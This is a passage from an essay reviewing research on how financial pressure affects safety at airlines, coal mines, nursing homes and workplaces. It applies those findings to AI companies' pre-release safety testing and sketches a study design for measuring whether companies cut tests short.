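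Caskey and Ozel could not observe managers' motives, so they inferred pressure on firms from whether they made their forecasts. A firm that worked its staff hard for some other reason might both make its forecast and have more injuries. Firms also don't report safety spending separately, so the researchers had to use a broader category of costs.

Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 also suggests that safety suffers most when a financial target is within reach. Airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. This is hard to reconcile with Rose's results, which imply that an airline doing much worse than usual should have more accidents.

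Coal mines allow a more direct test of stock market ownership, because the same mine can pass from a private owner to a listed one. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, used records on 4,257 American mines. Under listed owners, output per hour rose by 13.2% and deaths rose about fourfold relative to the average. Violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%, but Gilje and Wittry found no increase in the most obviously dangerous practices. Managers seem to have taken risks that they didn't expect to go wrong.

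The effect appeared only in years when coal prices were falling. A private owner who runs the business knows when poor results are bad luck, but distant shareholders may blame the managers, who then have a reason to get more out of each mine. The effect was also limited to mines near the company's headquarters, perhaps because private owners had taken more care where they lived among the miners. The main weakness is that companies choose which mines to buy or list, and only 68 of the 1,411 owners were ever listed. But safety at these mines was not already worsening before they changed hands.

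Activist investors, who buy shares and then campaign for changes, seem to have a similar effect. *Institutional Investor Activism and Employee Safety* finds more injuries and illness at the companies they target. *Three Essays on Corporate Policy in Workplace Safety and Health* (2021), a University of Alabama dissertation, reports the same for activist hedge funds. Activists often pick companies that are already in trouble, so it is hard to tell whether they caused the harm. INSEAD Knowledge's *Shareholder Activism at What Price?* gives the example of TCI, a hedge fund that publicly urged Google to cut staff and pay two months before Google announced 12,000 layoffs. Google's founders control the votes, so TCI could not have forced the decision, and the timing doesn't show whether TCI influenced them.

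### Why private equity had opposite effects

Private equity funds buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell them at a profit within several years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied 1,674 American nursing homes that such funds bought between 2000 and 2017. They used records on 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

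In a simple comparison, deaths during the stay or the next 90 days rose by about 2%. But the homes also admitted healthier patients after the purchase, which could hide a decline in care. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this by using the distance to fund-owned homes, because patients tend to choose a home nearby for reasons unrelated to their health. With this correction, going to a fund-owned home raised deaths by 11%. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the care, spent 3% fewer hours per patient, and the homes' interest payments more than tripled.

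The estimate depends heavily on the correction, as the gap between 2% and 11% shows. We also can't infer from it what would happen at a randomly chosen home, because the funds chose which homes to buy.

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that workers, by contrast, were safer after buyouts. They studied buyouts of listed American companies between 1997 and 2007 and compared each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry. Over the next four years, injuries per employee fell by 11.1% to 15.0% relative to the comparison group. Surprise inspections also found fewer violations, so the companies were probably not just hiding injuries. Injuries fell less after buyouts that used more debt, which fits Cohn and Wardlaw's findings.

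After private equity buyouts, injuries fell most at companies that many analysts had followed, and did not clearly fall at companies that were already private. Escaping quarterly scrutiny may therefore have helped, although Cohn and colleagues call that explanation speculative. The main difficulty in interpreting their results is that private equity funds pick companies they think they can improve.

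The two results make sense together if owners invest in safety when they expect to profit from it. When a worker is injured, a factory loses working time and sometimes pays a fine. The companies whose injury rates fell most were also more likely to return to the stock market, usually the most profitable way for a fund to sell. Nursing homes get about 75% of their revenue from the government, and research that Gupta and colleagues cite found that patients and their families respond weakly or not at all to information about quality. A fund could therefore cut staff without losing much business. This explanation is an inference, since the two studies cover different industries and kinds of harm.

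### How AI companies compare

A shortage of cash is the condition that least fits the leading AI companies. Anthropic, for example, can pay its first year of computing commitments several times over. But a large cash balance may be less reassuring than it looks, because when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself, cash balances no longer predicted injuries, while debt still did. Computing commitments work much like debt, so the strain may come later, as the annual payments grow. Smaller AI developers may already be in the same position as the smaller airlines in Rose's study.

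Today's AI companies are more like the mines that cut corners on safety when metal prices rose. When chips are scarce, AI companies lose more sales by using them for safety tests. The mining results suggest that safety work could suffer in a boom even at a company with plenty of money.

Quarterly targets are new to Anthropic. At its listing price it had about 18 billion shares, including staff options, so the two cents a share in Caskey and Ozel's study would be worth about $360 million. If delaying a new model costs $70 million a week, a five-week delay would cost about the same amount, and nearly all of that would come out of profit. A manager would therefore have a reason to resist the delay if earnings were close to the forecast. OpenAI has no public forecast to meet, and skipping a test would barely change Alphabet's or Meta's quarterly earnings.

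Customers can't judge an AI company's dangerous-capability tests, much as families can't fully judge a nursing home. Pollution may be a better comparison, because it harms people who are not customers. UCLA Anderson Review cites a 2022 study in which American firms under pressure to meet their forecasts released 15% more toxins.

The evidence that inspection helps is fairly strong. When the government closed or moved mine inspection offices, listed mines that were then farther from an inspector committed more violations, while private ones did not. *OSHA saves lives and jobs* (Michaels, 2012) reports a study in which injury claims fell by 9.4% over the four years after workplaces were chosen at random for inspection. Michaels ran the federal workplace safety agency at the time and had an interest in the result, but random selection makes this better evidence of cause than most of the other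 studies. No authority routinely inspects frontier models before release, so AI companies probably have at least as much freedom to vary their safety work as the small airlines did.

Disclosure may help where inspectors are scarce. Gilje and Wittry cite research on a law that made publicly listed mine owners include their safety records in financial reports. Safety improved at those mines, and output per worker fell.

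Protecting workers from retaliation also matters for safety. Many American states began forbidding employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or claiming compensation. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) attributes 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to that change. AI researchers can find other jobs more easily than most miners, but the Illinois ban on retaliation covers only some AI researchers.

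### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of these studies measure harm to a company's own workers, and the company pays for part of that harm. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs the firm about $99,000, partly because workers want higher wages for dangerous jobs. The victims of an AI accident may have no connection with the company, so they can't ask for higher wages or refuse to work there. Financial pressure could therefore reduce protection for outsiders more than it did for workers.

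Researchers also have no series of injuries to analyse for catastrophic AI accidents. Rose analysed about 980 airline accidents and still got an imprecise answer. The imaginary company in the worked example has a 2.9% risk of a serious accident per model, so it would have to release about 34 models to expect one. A company could therefore take much greater risks for years without its accident record visibly changing, and the coal study suggests that listed companies take their risks with these unlikely accidents.

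Most of the injury studies found changes of 5% to 15%, whereas the imaginary company left ten times the ideal risk simply because it paid for a tenth of the harm. The studies measure what happens when financial pressure changes, but not how far safety falls short in an ordinary year, which could be the larger problem. The published studies may also exaggerate the link between financial pressure and safety, because journals tend to prefer striking results.

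### A study of AI companies

A study of AI companies would do better to count tests than accidents. Before testing a new model, each company would give independent researchers a dated list of its planned tests and the hours it expected them to take. After the release, the researchers would record which tests the company had finished, who cut the others short and why. This record would include successes that would otherwise go unnoticed, as well as failures.

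To separate investors from rivals, the researchers could copy the credit crisis test. A sharp fall in technology shares makes it harder for every AI company to raise money, but it hurts most those that need money soon. For company i in month t, the comparison could be

y_it = α_i + δ_t + λN_it + β(F_t × N_it) + γR_it + error

y is the share of planned testing hours that the company completed before release. N is the money it must raise over the next year as a share of its spending, F is the size of the fall in technology stocks, and R records whether a close rival has just launched a model. α accounts for each company's usual habits, and δ accounts for anything that affects all the companies in the same month. β should be negative if investor pressure cuts testing, and γ should be negative if rivals' launches cut it. The researchers would also need data on idle chips, because a slump could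 free computing power for tests and hide the effect of investor pressure.

Suppose companies normally finish 90% of their planned tests but only 80% under pressure. If the tests were independent, a study would need about 200 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. But a manager who skips one test on a model will probably skip others. If each model had 20 tests and the correlation between them were 0.3, the study would need 6.7 times as many tests, or about 2,700 in total. Five companies that each released six models a year would produce 600 tests a year, so the study would need about four and a half years of releases, even if half of them came under pressure.

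Companies could improve their scores by planning fewer tests. Outside experts who did not know a company's finances could judge whether each plan was adequate and compare it with the plan for the previous model.

Most of this information, including test logs, refused requests for chips and cash forecasts, is available only inside the companies. The Illinois auditors will see some of it, but researchers would need a legal right to combine what auditors find at different companies. Regulators could also choose at random which releases to inspect closely. If inspected companies completed more of their tests than uninspected ones, and the difference was largest when companies most needed money, that would be strong evidence that financial pressure was leading the uninspected companies to cut tests short.
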